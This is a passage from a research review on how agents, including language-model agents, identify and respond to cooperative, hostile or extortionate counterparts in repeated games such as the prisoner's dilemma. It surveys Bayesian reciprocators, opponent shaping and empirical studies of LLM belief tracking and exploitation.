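The agent also has to smooth its estimates to avoid overreacting to noise, which makes it slower to detect real changes. In the fruit-gathering game, each new observation had a weight of 2%, so the estimate took 34 steps to move halfway to a new value. When the partner changed policy quickly, it sometimes changed again before the agent had adjusted.

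### The Bayesian reciprocator

A more recent approach infers what the counterpart cares about. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed an agent that values its counterpart's payoff in proportion to its belief that the counterpart is the same kind of agent. With a single counterpart, its utility is

U = own payoff + B × counterpart's payoff,

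where B is the probability that the counterpart is also a Bayesian reciprocator. If B is near 1, the agent cares about both payoffs equally. If B is near 0, it is selfish.

Suppose two players, Alice and Bob, take turns deciding whether to pay 1 point to give the other 3. A reciprocator pays when 3B is more than 1, which means B must be above one third. Bob starts with a 50% belief that Alice is a reciprocator, 25% that she is an altruist, who always pays, and 25% that she is selfish and never pays. If 5% of moves are accidents, Bob's beliefs change as follows.

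| What Bob has seen | Reciprocator | Altruist | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Alice moved first and gave | 66% | 33% | 2% |
| Alice moved first and kept | 9% | 5% | 86% |
| Bob kept, then Alice kept | 66% | 2% | 33% |
| Bob kept, then Alice gave | 9% | 86% | 5% |

Bob avoids mistaking retaliation for hostility by considering what Alice would think of him. His belief that she is a reciprocator drops to 9% when she keeps her points without provocation, but rises to 66% when she keeps them after he has kept his, because a reciprocator would by then think he was selfish.

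To do this, Bob has to know what Alice believes about him, which depends on what she thinks he believes about her, and so on without end. The researchers avoid this regress by assuming that both players have seen the same events and know it. Alice's beliefs about Bob are then the ones any outside observer would form from the shared history.

In simulations, the agent usually identified selfish players after a few interactions. It took longer to tell altruists from other reciprocators, since both cooperate at first. When successful types spread through a population of ten, reciprocators became the most common type if each pair interacted at least three times. With nine interactions per pair, they still beat selfish players when nearly 30% of moves were errors, whereas cooperative rules such as tit-for-tat and Pavlov failed above 10%. The payoffs and the number of options changed with every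 interaction, so no fixed rule for the prisoner's dilemma could have played these games. In the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, reciprocators also did better than the standard rules in most of the conditions tested.

They were less robust to errors of perception. When players met only once and judged each other by what they had observed, selfish players took over if about 7.5% or more of observations were wrong. Such errors mean that players no longer agree on what happened, much as private records undermine the leading eight.

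Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that nobody can fake a reciprocator's behaviour without adopting it. This seems too strong, because their selfish players maximise the payoff of the current interaction and never build up trust in order to betray it later, as a patient cheat could. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 99% chance that Alice is a reciprocator and a 1% chance that she is selfish. If she then keeps her points, his belief that she is a reciprocator falls only to 84%, and he goes on giving. After a second betrayal it falls to 22%, and he stops. Changing its belief by degrees helps the agent forgive accidents, but it also lets a cheat with a good record betray the agent once without losing its cooperation, and a single betrayal could be ruinous if the stakes are high.

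*Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games* (2025) also combines reciprocity with inference. After each round, the agent updates its estimate of how the counterpart responds to earlier moves.

### Shaping a counterpart that learns

All these methods are ways to identify the counterpart. If the counterpart is learning, the agent can also influence what the counterpart learns, which researchers call opponent shaping. The first well-known method was LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), by Foerster and colleagues.

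An ordinary learner adjusts its policy in the direction that raises its own payoff, assuming the counterpart will stay as it is. A LOLA agent assumes that the counterpart is about to take a learning step of its own. If the agent's policy is θ₁, the counterpart's is θ₂, their expected payoffs are V₁ and V₂, and the counterpart's step size is η, the agent moves θ₁ in the direction

∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η × ∂V₁/∂θ₂ × ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂.

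The first term is what an ordinary learner would use. The second multiplies how much the agent would gain from a change in the counterpart's policy by how much the agent can affect that change.

Take a very long prisoner's dilemma in which the counterpart cooperates with a fixed probability *y*. The agent returns cooperation with probability *a*, and always defects after a defection. The average payoffs are

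V₁ = 1 + 4*y* − *ay* − *ay*² for the agent, and

V₂ = 1 + 4*ay* − *y* − *ay*² for the counterpart.

Suppose *a* and *y* are both 0.5. The first term is then −0.75, so an ordinary learner returns less cooperation, because each act of cooperation loses it points. The second term is 9η, because the agent would gain 3 points for each unit increase in *y*, and raising *a* strengthens the counterpart's incentive to cooperate at a rate of 3. If η is above 1/12, the total is positive and the LOLA agent returns more cooperation. It learns to reciprocate because reciprocating teaches the counterpart to cooperate.

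Raileanu and colleagues note that LOLA agents discovered strategies like tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma while pursuing only their own interests. But a LOLA agent needs to know or estimate its counterpart's payoffs and how the counterpart learns. In the example, an agent that wrongly expects its counterpart to learn quickly will keep rewarding a program that never changes. Rizvee adds that neither LOLA nor Meta-MAPG, a successor that also accounts for the agent's own future learning, is suited to sudden policy changes.

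A hostile agent can also use shaping. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu and colleagues (2022) dropped the assumption about how the counterpart learns. Their agent plays many rounds against a learner, observes how the learner changes, and finds by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward over the whole process. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it learned to extort ordinary learners as Press and Dyson had described.

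*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) combines identification and shaping. It trains sequence models, the kind of network behind language models, against a varied pool of partners. To score well, an agent must infer within each episode whom it is facing and adapt without changing its parameters. A counterpart can steer this adaptation, which leaves the agent open to extortion. But when two such agents train together, each tries to shape the other, and the mutual pressure leads them to cooperate. The result suggests that training against varied partners can replace built-in assumptions about how others learn. It does not show that the agents would cooperate with a partner unlike any in the pool.

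### What a model adds to a good fixed rule

Opponent modelling is worthwhile only if it yields a higher payoff than a simple rule such as TFT. The table shows the most it could add in the usual prisoner's dilemma by comparing a TFT agent's expected total payoff at δ = 0.9 with that of an agent that knows the counterpart's type from the start and plays the best reply.

| Counterpart | TFT agent | Agent that knows the type | Difference |
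|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| ALLD | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| RANDOM | 21.75 | 30 | 8.25 |
| TFT | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| GRIM | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| **Average** | **24.15** | **30** | **5.85** |

About two thirds of the gain comes from exploiting ALLC (always cooperate). An agent that only protects itself and cooperates where possible gains 1.85 points on average, or about 8%. A real agent would gain even less, because it also loses points on the probes that reveal its counterpart's type.

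A forgiving fixed rule also does surprisingly well against counterparts that switch strategies. The next table covers the six switches in Hernandez-Leal and colleagues' experiment, with the same payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. The figures for generous tit-for-tat, which forgives one defection in three, are expected scores calculated from the rules of the game.

| Switch after 50 rounds | BPR+ | Generous TFT | Agent told of every switch |
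|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD to TFT | 1.67 | 1.74 | 2.0 |
| ALLD to Pavlov | 1.93 | 1.71 | 2.0 |
| TFT to ALLD | 1.90 | 1.83 | 2.0 |
| Pavlov to ALLD | 1.92 | 1.83 | 2.0 |
| TFT to Pavlov | 2.98 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Pavlov to TFT | 2.99 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| **Average** | **2.23** | **2.18** | **2.33** |

BPR+ had correct models of all three strategies before play began, which added about 0.05 points a round to its score. The two other learning methods in the experiment averaged 2.00 and 1.60, well below what generous tit-for-tat would have earned. Generous tit-for-tat keeps no model of its opponent, but it sometimes cooperates at random after a defection, which reveals when a defector has become a cooperator.

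These comparisons favour fixed rules because decades of research went into finding good ones for the prisoner's dilemma. Most other settings have no known rule like TFT. The best recent evidence on when modelling an opponent helps comes from a competitive game. *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (Petran and Edelkamp, 2027) studied two agents that race to collect food on a grid they can only partly see. Only one learner received a map of where its rival was probably heading.

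On a map with scattered food, where an even split gives each side 3.5 items, the opponent model helped the learner collect about 0.3 to 0.6 more items against rivals that were also looking for food, provided training had gone well. It helped very little against a rival that followed the learner, because the learner already knew its own position. It also helped little where food was plentiful, because losing one item to the rival hardly mattered.

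Petran and Edelkamp then blanked out the map during play. In thick fog, the agent's score against its training rival fell from 3.33 to 2.23, below the 2.69 of the learner that never had a model. When the model fails, an agent that relies on it can do worse than one that never had it, although part of the drop may have occurred because the network had never seen a blank map in training. In setups where learning was unstable, the model had mainly made training steadier, and the agent kept much of its advantage even with the map blanked out.

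This evidence bears only indirectly on trust. One side's gain in the food race was the other's loss, so there were no cooperative counterparts to recognise. Each setup also had only three training runs. The main finding was that a model of the counterpart is most useful when the counterpart's conduct depends on something the agent can't see, and this probably carries over to judging trust. A purchasing agent would gain more from predicting that its supplier is running short of money than from predicting that a tit-for-tat supplier will copy its last move.

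### Partners missing from the list

Most of these experiments tested agents on kinds of partner they had been designed or trained to handle. When Albrecht and colleagues measured how fast HBA learned, its list of types always included the partner's true type. The Bayesian reciprocator's prior covered every type in its tournaments. Wang and colleagues trained their network on two policies and tested it on those two and mixtures of them. Petran and Edelkamp's "unseen" forager was new to the part of the agent that chose moves, but the opponent model had encountered it before. The reported speeds are therefore best cases for an agent that meets an unfamiliar kind of partner.

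BPR+ recognised a known defector in about three rounds. In another test, where it had never met ALLD, it took about sixty rounds to notice the new strategy, explore, and learn a reply. At δ = 0.9, the swaps would almost always have ended by then.

An agent can also keep failing indefinitely if its list of possible counterpart types is wrong. In one of Albrecht and colleagues' examples, the agent must match the moves of a counterpart that alternates left, right, left, right. The agent's only hypothesis is that the counterpart alternates right, left, right, left, so it makes the wrong move every time, always expecting to succeed in the next round. Adding a model that learns from the counterpart's moves solves this, because the agent's beliefs gradually shift toward that model as its predictions improve.

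The agent also needs a fallback strategy for when it has no good model. Albrecht and colleagues suggest that an agent that keeps rejecting its types could play the strategy with the best guaranteed payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means defecting in every round, which treats every unfamiliar counterpart as hostile. When many rounds remain, mistaking a cooperative counterpart for a hostile one usually loses the agent more than the opposite mistake, so tit-for-tat is a better fallback unless a single betrayal would be ruinous.

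## Whether language models identify whom they are playing

The agents in the last section had a purpose-built way of judging a counterpart, such as a list of types or a network trained on examples. A language model agent usually has only the written history and what it learned in training. If it writes that the other player seems to be copying its moves and then cooperates, this doesn't prove that it recognised tit-for-tat (TFT) or cooperated for that reason. Researchers have therefore also interrupted the models' reasoning and examined their internal activity.

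### A model's verdict after every sentence

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B play 250 games of thirty rounds, with fifty games against each of the five standard types. The model wrote out its reasoning before every move. The researchers later cut this reasoning off after the first sentence, after the second, and so on. At each cut they asked the model two multiple-choice questions: which of the five types it was playing, and whether it would cooperate or defect. They recorded the probability it gave each answer. They also asked both questions before the first sentence, when the model had the payoffs and the history but had not yet reasoned about them.

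The table gives averages over all rounds.

| Counterpart | Correct type, before reasoning | Correct type, after reasoning | Chance of best move, before reasoning | Chance of best move, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| ALLC | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| TFT | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |
| RANDOM | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| GRIM | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |

Random guessing would identify the right type 20% of the time. Reasoning made a large difference to how well the model recognized always-cooperate (ALLC), but almost none to how well it recognized tit-for-tat (TFT). Against TFT, reasoning also halved the model's chance of choosing the best move.

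The model's better moves against the other four types depended less on recognizing them than it appears from the table. Before reasoning, the model's chance of defecting was about 30% against each of ALLC, ALLD, RANDOM and TFT. Reasoning raised it to 83%, 94%, 87% and 65%, respectively. Defecting is the best move against all of these types except TFT, so the model could choose the best move against RANDOM in 87% of cases while identifying RANDOM in only 26%.

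The 88% for GRIM is also misleading, because defection counts as the best move once the model has triggered GRIM's retaliation. The model's average chance of defecting was 63% in the first ten rounds and 93% in the last ten, so most of its "best" moves probably came after it had ended cooperation itself. Cooperating with GRIM for all thirty rounds would have earned the model 90 points, while defecting in every round would have earned it 34.

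Recognising ALLC led the model to exploit it. To tell ALLC from TFT and GRIM, the model first had to defect. In one game it cooperated for seven rounds, defected in the eighth, and never cooperated again, finishing with 136 points to ALLC's 21. Over all the ALLC games, its average belief in the correct type rose from 65% in the first ten rounds to 98% in the next ten, and its chance of defecting rose from 60% to 92%. Testing for ALLC was a reasonable gamble for a selfish player, because with a 70% chance of another round, finding out whether a counterpart is ALLC or GRIM is worthwhile if ALLC is at least 29% likely.

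### Mistakes that no observer could avoid

The model's input covered only the ten most recent rounds, and some types would have looked identical to any observer with the same window. If the model first defects against GRIM in round 3 and keeps defecting, TFT would make the same moves as GRIM. From round 14, the window would contain only mutual defection, so ALLD would fit as well. An observer that ruled out every type it could and guessed among the rest would name GRIM correctly in about 38% of the thirty rounds.

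The model scored 21% on GRIM and 51% on TFT, an average of 36%. Its better score on TFT may therefore reflect little more than a habit of answering "TFT" when the opponent could be either. It already had this habit before it reasoned, when it scored 49% on TFT and 10% on GRIM. The comparison is only rough, because the model sometimes cooperated in its games against TFT, and any return to cooperation after a defection distinguishes TFT from GRIM.

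The same explanation does not cover the model's failure to recognise RANDOM. The other four types follow fixed rules, and ten coin flips have less than a 1% chance of matching any of them. An ideal observer that considered the five types equally likely at the start would name RANDOM correctly in almost nine rounds out of ten, with nearly all of its mistakes in the first few. The model's average belief in RANDOM was only 39% even in the last ten rounds. Tirapongprasert and colleagues attribute its difficulty to RANDOM's lack of a pattern, but an observer that knows the other four rules can identify RANDOM by that lack.

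The error did no harm here, but it could matter a great deal to a purchasing agent. A supplier with an unreliable warehouse may seem to behave randomly, and the agent has to distinguish it from one that is retaliating for an earlier bad batch.

### How the model lost the right answer

In 94.6% of the rounds against tit-for-tat (TFT) where the model ended up misidentifying its opponent, it had identified it correctly earlier in the same reasoning. In one example from round 10, the model's belief that it was playing TFT twice rose to nearly 100% and collapsed, then stayed near 100% from about the fiftieth sentence. At sentence 67, the model went back to one of its own defections, in round 3, and started to reinterpret the history. By sentence 75, its belief in TFT had disappeared and its probability of defecting was rising. The model could still see all nine earlier rounds, including TFT's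 opening cooperation, which was enough to rule out at least an opponent that always defects (ALLD).

The 94.6% figure overstates how close the model came to succeeding. TFT was its first guess, before any reasoning, in about half of the rounds, and its belief swung widely afterwards. A model that switches among five answers over dozens of sentences will often reach the right one by chance. The figure does show that in most of these failures, the model had considered TFT and then dropped it.

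Tirapongprasert and colleagues trace this partly to how the model used its reasoning. Against ALLC and ALLD, it spent about 31% of its sentences on identifying the counterpart. In the more ambiguous games it spent about half that share, and by the middle of the game nearly half of its sentences recited the history or backtracked. It made the decisive calculations late and hurriedly. It typically settled on a verdict 29% of the way through its reasoning against ALLD and 40% against ALLC, but 82% against GRIM and 88% against TFT. It also expressed confusion less often as the game went on, whether or not it was right, so wrong beliefs became harder to correct. In the TFT games, this added to the self-confirming suspicion described earlier. Over the thirty rounds, the model's average belief that it was playing TFT fell from 56% to 43%, while its chance of defecting rose from 55% to 73%.

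The researchers also checked whether the written reasoning affected the move, since a model might decide first and write the justification afterwards. For all five types, changes in the model's belief about the counterpart predicted later changes in its intended move better than the reverse. The link was strongest against ALLC and ALLD, which the model usually identified correctly. The researchers also deleted single sentences from the reasoning and measured how much the model's later predictions changed. In a game against ALLC, deleting the sentence that first noted the counterpart's steady cooperation affected the later sentences in which the model reached its decision.

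Using a technique that estimates which words a network's intermediate layers favor, the researchers detected words such as "vulnerable", "sucker" and "naive", mostly early in the model's reasoning. In 97% of the rounds where the technique detected such words, the model never wrote any of them. In one tit-for-tat game, the technique detected "exploit" about 600 tokens (short pieces of text) before the model first wrote it, and the model later defected.

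A fear of being exploited could explain why reasoning pushed the model toward defection, but this evidence for it is weak. Words related to "exploit" were also common against ALLC, which the model was exploiting, and the technique doesn't show who is exploiting whom. An experimenter could suppress these internal signals and see whether the model defects less. Tirapongprasert and colleagues suggest this kind of experiment but have not run it.

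### Internal beliefs and stated beliefs

A model might hold better information than it reports when interrupted and asked. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tested this in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* by comparing the answers of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B with what they could extract from the models' internal activations. They trained a linear readout, a weighted sum of the activations, to predict the true answer from the model's state just before it chose a move. The models had to reply with the move alone, so they could not reason in writing first.

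The games were a simplified poker, a word game in which one player hides its identity, and repeated games with two actions and randomly drawn payoffs. In the repeated games, the counterpart chose each action with a fixed probability, regardless of earlier moves. The study therefore tests whether models can recognise something like RANDOM with various cooperation rates, but not whether they can recognise TFT.

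The readout was more accurate than the model's stated answer in four of the five tasks. The exception was guessing the secret word in the word game, where the researchers had to use a cruder readout.

Such a readout could in principle do the inference itself, using moves that the model had merely stored. To check this, Sobotka and colleagues trained the same kind of formula directly on the moves and payoffs. This formula did almost as well as the readout at estimating how often the counterpart chose each action, so the model may have done little more than count for that task. But the formula stayed near chance at identifying which of two described types the counterpart was, while the readout did much better, so the model must have done part of that inference itself.

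The models' internal beliefs became less accurate as the task got harder, though. In the easiest version of the type task, the prompt gave each type's probability of choosing action A, for instance 28% and 63%. Readouts from the larger models identified the right type more than 75% of the time. A perfect score was impossible because some pairs of types were almost identical. When each type had different probabilities in "red" and "blue" rounds, accuracy fell below 65%. When the models had to work out each type's behaviour from its payoffs, accuracy sometimes fell almost to chance. Judging real suppliers is more like the harder versions, because a firm's conduct depends on its costs and circumstances, and the purchasing agent has to work out what those imply.

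The models also became worse at learning as a game went on. Sobotka and colleagues measured how far each move shifted the models' log odds between two types and compared this with the shift that Bayes' rule requires. Early shifts in Llama's internal belief were about the right size, but later ones were too small. By round 10, the correlation between actual and required shifts had dropped to less than half its initial value.

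In the purchasing agent example, a sound batch should multiply the odds that a firm is cooperative by nine. An agent that shifts its log odds only half as far would multiply them by three. It would then need a lead of five batches instead of three to reach 99 to 1, which takes about six rounds on average instead of 3.7. Sluggish updating does the most harm when a counterpart changes its behaviour after a long record of good conduct. Some of the measured decline may be an artefact, because late in a clear-cut game new evidence only moves a belief from, say, 99.9% to 99.99%, and a readout may not register such small differences.

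The readout recovered the counterpart's first and most recent moves more easily than those in between. Sobotka and colleagues warn that a hostile counterpart could exploit this by cooperating at the start, cheating in the middle and behaving well again near the end. The warning is plausible, but they didn't test it, and information that is harder to extract may still influence the model's choice.

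### Acting on a belief

Identifying a counterpart helps an agent only if it acts on that knowledge. Sobotka and colleagues calculated that, in the two-action games, choosing the best reply to its own internal belief would have raised a model's expected payoff in about 95% of games. The models also failed to act on the beliefs they stated.

The 95% figure counts every improvement, however small, and some improvement is possible whenever a model gives even a slight probability to the worse action. The size of the loss is more informative. Llama 3.1 70B covered only 34% of the distance between choosing at random and choosing perfectly, and acting on its internal belief would have closed 96% of the remaining gap.

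Some of this has causes other than a failure to use beliefs about the counterpart. When payoffs are drawn independently at random, half of all games have one action that is better whatever the counterpart does. A model that picks the worse action in such a game has failed to compare its own four payoffs, and no belief about its counterpart would help. The models were also biased toward the action labeled A. When A was better, they often gave it a probability above 90%, but when B was better, they gave B a much lower probability. They still favored A when the researchers listed B first.

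The researchers then tried to strengthen the link between belief and action. In the repeated games, pushing a model's activations toward a different belief moved its play in the intended direction in about 70% of trials, against 50% by chance. Writing the internal belief into the prompt changed the model's choices far more and reduced the bias toward A, but it didn't reliably raise payoffs. So telling an agent whom it is facing may not be enough, because it can still draw the wrong conclusion.

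### Newer models that reason before answering

Sobotka and colleagues repeated the tests that need no access to activations on three newer commercial models. GPT-5.4 mini answered directly, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasoned in writing first. The two reasoning models stated more accurate beliefs in almost every task. They did better with red and blue rounds than without them, presumably because the extra probabilities gave them more evidence. They also showed little bias toward either letter. Their updating still became less accurate as the game went on, but more slowly than in the other models.

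GPT-5.4 mini had nearly closed the gap between belief and action in the two-action games. Choosing the best reply to its own stated belief would have improved its expected payoff in only 8.5% of them. With three actions, the share rose to 28.1%. Sobotka and colleagues take this as a sign that more complex games reopen the gap. One likely reason is that beliefs about the counterpart matter more often in larger games. If payoffs are random, one action is best whatever the counterpart does in about half of games where each side has two actions, but in only one in nine where each side has three.

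These results make it unlikely that the 14-billion-parameter model's error rates apply to much stronger systems. They don't show how well stronger systems would do against TFT, because none of these counterparts reacted to the model. In the belief-tracing study, written reasoning also helped with ALLC and ALLD, which ignore the other side's moves, but it hurt with TFT. Running the same test on a leading model of late 2026, with the whole history visible, would show whether that weakness remains.

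### Sampling one hypothesis and replying to it

Several research groups have tried to fix these problems by giving the language model a fixed procedure. One is Kang's method, described earlier, in which the agent draws one hypothesis about the counterpart according to its current beliefs and plays a best reply to it. In the experiments, the language model read the history and named a strategy from the menu. The agent then simulated several plans against that strategy and adopted the one that scored highest. The model therefore never had to turn a belief into a move by itself, the step that Sobotka and colleagues found unreliable.

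Kang's self-play simulations compared three ways of using the same model: answering at once with its reasoning switched off, predicting the counterpart's next move and replying to it, and sampling a strategy and simulating plans. Each setting had twenty games of at least 200 rounds, with a 75% chance of continuing after each round from then on. As the theory predicted, looking one move ahead generally didn't sustain cooperation. Sampling and simulating did, even when the agents had to learn their own payoffs from noisy results. But when a cooperative program plays a copy of itself, there is no exploiter to detect, so these games provide little evidence about whether agents wrongly trust hostile counterparts.

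Drawing hypotheses at random is also useful because the agent sometimes acts on an unlikely one and so tests it. Suppose an agent is stuck in mutual defection and gives TFT a 10% chance and ALLD 90%. It will draw TFT about once in ten rounds and cooperate. If the counterpart is TFT, it will cooperate in the next round, which shows the agent that it isn't playing ALLD. This could have ended the 14-billion-parameter model's mutual defection, but only where the probability it gave TFT hadn't already fallen close to zero.

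The same randomness is dangerous when the counterpart is unforgiving. Suppose both sides are cooperating, and the agent gives GRIM a 90% chance and ALLC 10%. At δ = 0.9 it should keep cooperating, because defecting as a test is worthwhile only if ALLC is at least 44% likely. An agent that draws a fresh hypothesis every round will draw ALLC one time in ten and defect. If the counterpart is GRIM, the agent has a 65% chance of ending cooperation for good within ten rounds. Kang's menus left out strategies this hard to tell apart, so the problem doesn't appear in the experiments. An agent dealing with real strangers would do better to weigh all its hypotheses together before making any move it can't take back.

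### Letting the model write its own hypotheses

A menu is no help if the counterpart's strategy isn't on it. Hypothetical Minds, an earlier agent design, has the language model write its own hypotheses in plain language, for example that the counterpart copies the agent's last move. Liu, Zhang and Wen (2026), in *Solving Repeated Games with Large Language Model*, describe how it scores them. Each round, the model predicts the counterpart's move under each of its three best hypotheses. A correct prediction counts as *r* = 1 and a wrong one as *r* = −1, and the hypothesis's value *V* moves three tenths of the way toward that result:

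new *V* = *V* + 0.3(*r* − *V*).

The agent relies on a hypothesis once its value reaches 0.7.

A hypothesis that starts at 0 needs four correct predictions in a row to reach the threshold, which is fast enough to be useful in a ten-round contract. A single wrong prediction lowers a value from the maximum of 1 to 0.4, and two more correct ones bring it back above 0.7. The agent can therefore notice a change of strategy quickly, but it also loses confidence in a correct hypothesis after every accident, however long the earlier record. Under Bayes' rule, one bad batch after twenty good ones would only slightly reduce confidence that a firm sends sound parts 90% of the time. During a run of mutual defection, the hypotheses "always defects" and "copies my last move" both predict every move correctly.

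Liu and colleagues found that Hypothetical Minds can get stuck in this situation. Their prisoner's dilemma lasted ten rounds and had payoffs of 10, 6, 2 and 0. Against TFT, the agent defected for the 10 points, TFT copied it, and both went on defecting. Over the whole game, this earns 28 points, whereas cooperating throughout would have earned 54, even though TFT was set to defect in the tenth round regardless. The agent could predict TFT's next move but still scored less than it could have, as would any agent that plans only one move ahead.

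Their own design, Reflective Hypothetical Mind, adds a step in which the agent reviews past rounds and revises its plan. Against TFT, it ended the feud by choosing to cooperate, and the two players returned to steady cooperation. It is unclear which part of the design caused this. The review uses a measure of regret, which is the payoff the agent could have had from the best alternative minus the payoff it got, with the counterpart's move held fixed. In a prisoner's dilemma, this regret is always zero for defecting. It is 4 for cooperating with a cooperator and 2 for cooperating with a defector. Taken literally, the measure would push the agent toward more defection, so the return to cooperation more likely came from the model's written reflection on how the feud had started.

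The results in the prisoner's dilemma were mixed. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o with and without the added procedures, playing five games against each of six counterparts. The reflective agent earned the most against TFT, ALLD and a player called Surrender, which opens with defection and cooperates forever once the agent retaliates. Plain GPT-4o earned the most against GRIM and two language model players, one told to be cooperative and one told to act like a human. Overall, the added procedures did no better than simply asking the model for a move, though five games per pairing are too few to rank the methods with confidence. The procedures helped much more in a game where two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. In that game, the reflective agent earned the most against every counterpart tested.

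### Classifiers trained on noisy play

An agent could also leave the identification to a separate program. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) generated games played by ALLC, ALLD, TFT and Pavlov (also called win-stay lose-shift). In some of the games, 5% of moves were errors. They trained several kinds of classifier to name the strategy from the joint outcomes of a game's rounds. All did very well on error-free play. With errors, the most accurate, at about 94%, was an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence step by step and carries a memory forward. Simpler methods that took in the whole game as one flat list of numbers lost more accuracy.

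The 14-billion-parameter language model averaged 78% on ALLC, ALLD and TFT in games without errors. The comparison favors the classifier, which had only four possible answers and had trained on those same strategies. The games it was given must also have included enough defection to distinguish ALLC from TFT.

An agent that already knows the four rules can apply Bayes' rule directly instead of using a trained network. If it also knows the error rate and how common each rule is, no classifier can do better on average. Suppose 5% of moves are errors and the agent has just defected. TFT will defect in reply 95% of the time and ALLC 5% of the time, so each retaliation multiplies the odds in favour of TFT by 19. Errors can also provide this evidence when the agent doesn't choose to defect. An agent that means to cooperate throughout a ten-round game has a 37% chance of defecting by accident at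 least once in the first nine rounds, and the reply then helps to identify its counterpart.

Huynh and colleagues used their classifier to label language models' strategies, keeping only the games in which it was more than 90% confident. For GPT-4o, the most common label was win-stay lose-shift (34%), followed by ALLC (26%); ALLD made up 10%. These labels are much less certain than the classifier's accuracy suggests. A language model isn't following any of the four rules, so there is no correct label to check against, and the classifier can be confident simply because the other three rules fit worse. GRIM and RANDOM weren't among the options.

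The way the researchers counted labels also affects the percentages. A short game often fits more than one rule, so they added every other label consistent with the moves. Ten rounds of mutual cooperation fit ALLC, TFT and win-stay lose-shift, so such a game would count three times, while ten rounds of unprovoked defection would count once, as ALLD. If a model cooperated throughout half of its games and defected throughout the other half, ALLD would get only a quarter of the labels. A purchasing agent that looked up this profile before its first swap would underestimate how often the other firm's model defects.

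## Exploitation and needless defection by language model agents

How often a model defects doesn't show whether it defects against hostile partners rather than cooperative ones. A simple check is to have it play a constant defector and then a copy of itself.

In *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026) tested for both exploitation and needless defection in 16-round games with payoffs of 6, 4, 2 and 1. Against ALLD, which always defects, the best possible total is 32 points. Most models scored about 30, but Mistral Large averaged only 18.6 to 29.8, depending on the prompt. Two copies of the same model could earn 64 points each by cooperating throughout. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B did so. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1 averaged only 31 to 49, so they lost 15 to 33 points through needless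 defection, compared with the roughly 2 points most models lost by trusting ALLD.

ALLD is the easiest hostile partner to recognise, though. An extortioner cooperates often enough to keep its victim interested.

### Small models against extortionate and generous partners

In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested five open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Three are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and two are instruction-tuned models, trained mainly to follow requests. Each model played 50 games against each of four zero-determinant programs, two extortionate and two generous. Each game lasted 30 rounds, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt included the number of rounds and an instruction to maximise the model's own total score.

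The table gives two differences in cooperation rates, where 1 means 100 percentage points. The middle column is the model's rate with generous partners minus its rate with extortionate ones. The last column is its rate after mutual cooperation minus its rate after a betrayal, a round in which it cooperated and the partner defected.

| Model | Generous minus extortionate | Drop after betrayal |
|---|---|---|
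| Qwen3-8B | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B version) | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Olmo 3 Think (7B version) | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| **Reasoning models, average** | **0.29** | **0.49** |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| **Instruction-tuned models, average** | **−0.03** | **−0.07** |

Jung and colleagues conclude that instruction-tuned models comply passively and are easy to exploit, while reasoning models pursue short-term gains. Individual models varied a lot, however. Olmo barely distinguished between cooperative and hostile partners, and Gemma did slightly better. Llama behaved most strangely, cooperating more often after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation.

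It is also unclear whether a large gap in the middle column is a good result. The next table gives expected totals over 30 rounds, calculated from the programs' response probabilities.

| Partner | Model always cooperates | Partner's total in that case | Model always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 55 | 113 | 30 |
| Mild extortion | 73 | 101 | 30 |
| Mild generosity | 90 | 90 | 50 |
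| Strong generosity | 90 | 90 | 69 |

Steady cooperation earns the model more than steady defection against all four programs, so a model that only maximized its own points would cooperate with all of them until about the last round. Its gap would be close to zero, like that of a model that couldn't tell the programs apart. The reasoning models' games against extortioners mostly ended near mutual defection, at about 1 point a round for each side. Because these programs never lower their demands, the exploited model scores higher than the wary one, with 55 points to 30.

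Defecting against the generous programs is a clearer mistake, and Qwen's written reasoning helps explain it. In the third round of one game, Qwen let *p* be the probability that its partner would cooperate, calculated that cooperating would earn 3*p* and defecting 4*p* + 1, and defected. The calculation is correct for a single round, but it assumes that the partner is equally likely to cooperate whatever the model does.

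Jung and colleagues then gave only Qwen and Llama a reminder that the best strategy for a single round may not give the highest total over the game. The gap between Qwen's cooperation with generous partners and with extortionate ones rose from 0.53 to 0.80, because it kept cooperating with generous partners while its cooperation with extortionate ones still collapsed. Llama's gap hardly changed, from −0.12 to −0.10. A summary table in the paper lists Qwen's 0.80 next to the 0.29 average for all three reasoning models, which makes the effect look almost twice as large as it was.

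A separate test checked whether the models used a stranger's reputation, using single rounds in which the prompt included the stranger's recent moves and a public score from −5 to 5. Reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones, and instruction-tuned models 37 points more often. When the models were told that future partners would see their move, cooperation rose by 12 points among reasoning models and 4 points among instruction-tuned models. A purely selfish player would defect in an anonymous single round whatever the stranger's score, so neither group was acting only on its own payoffs.

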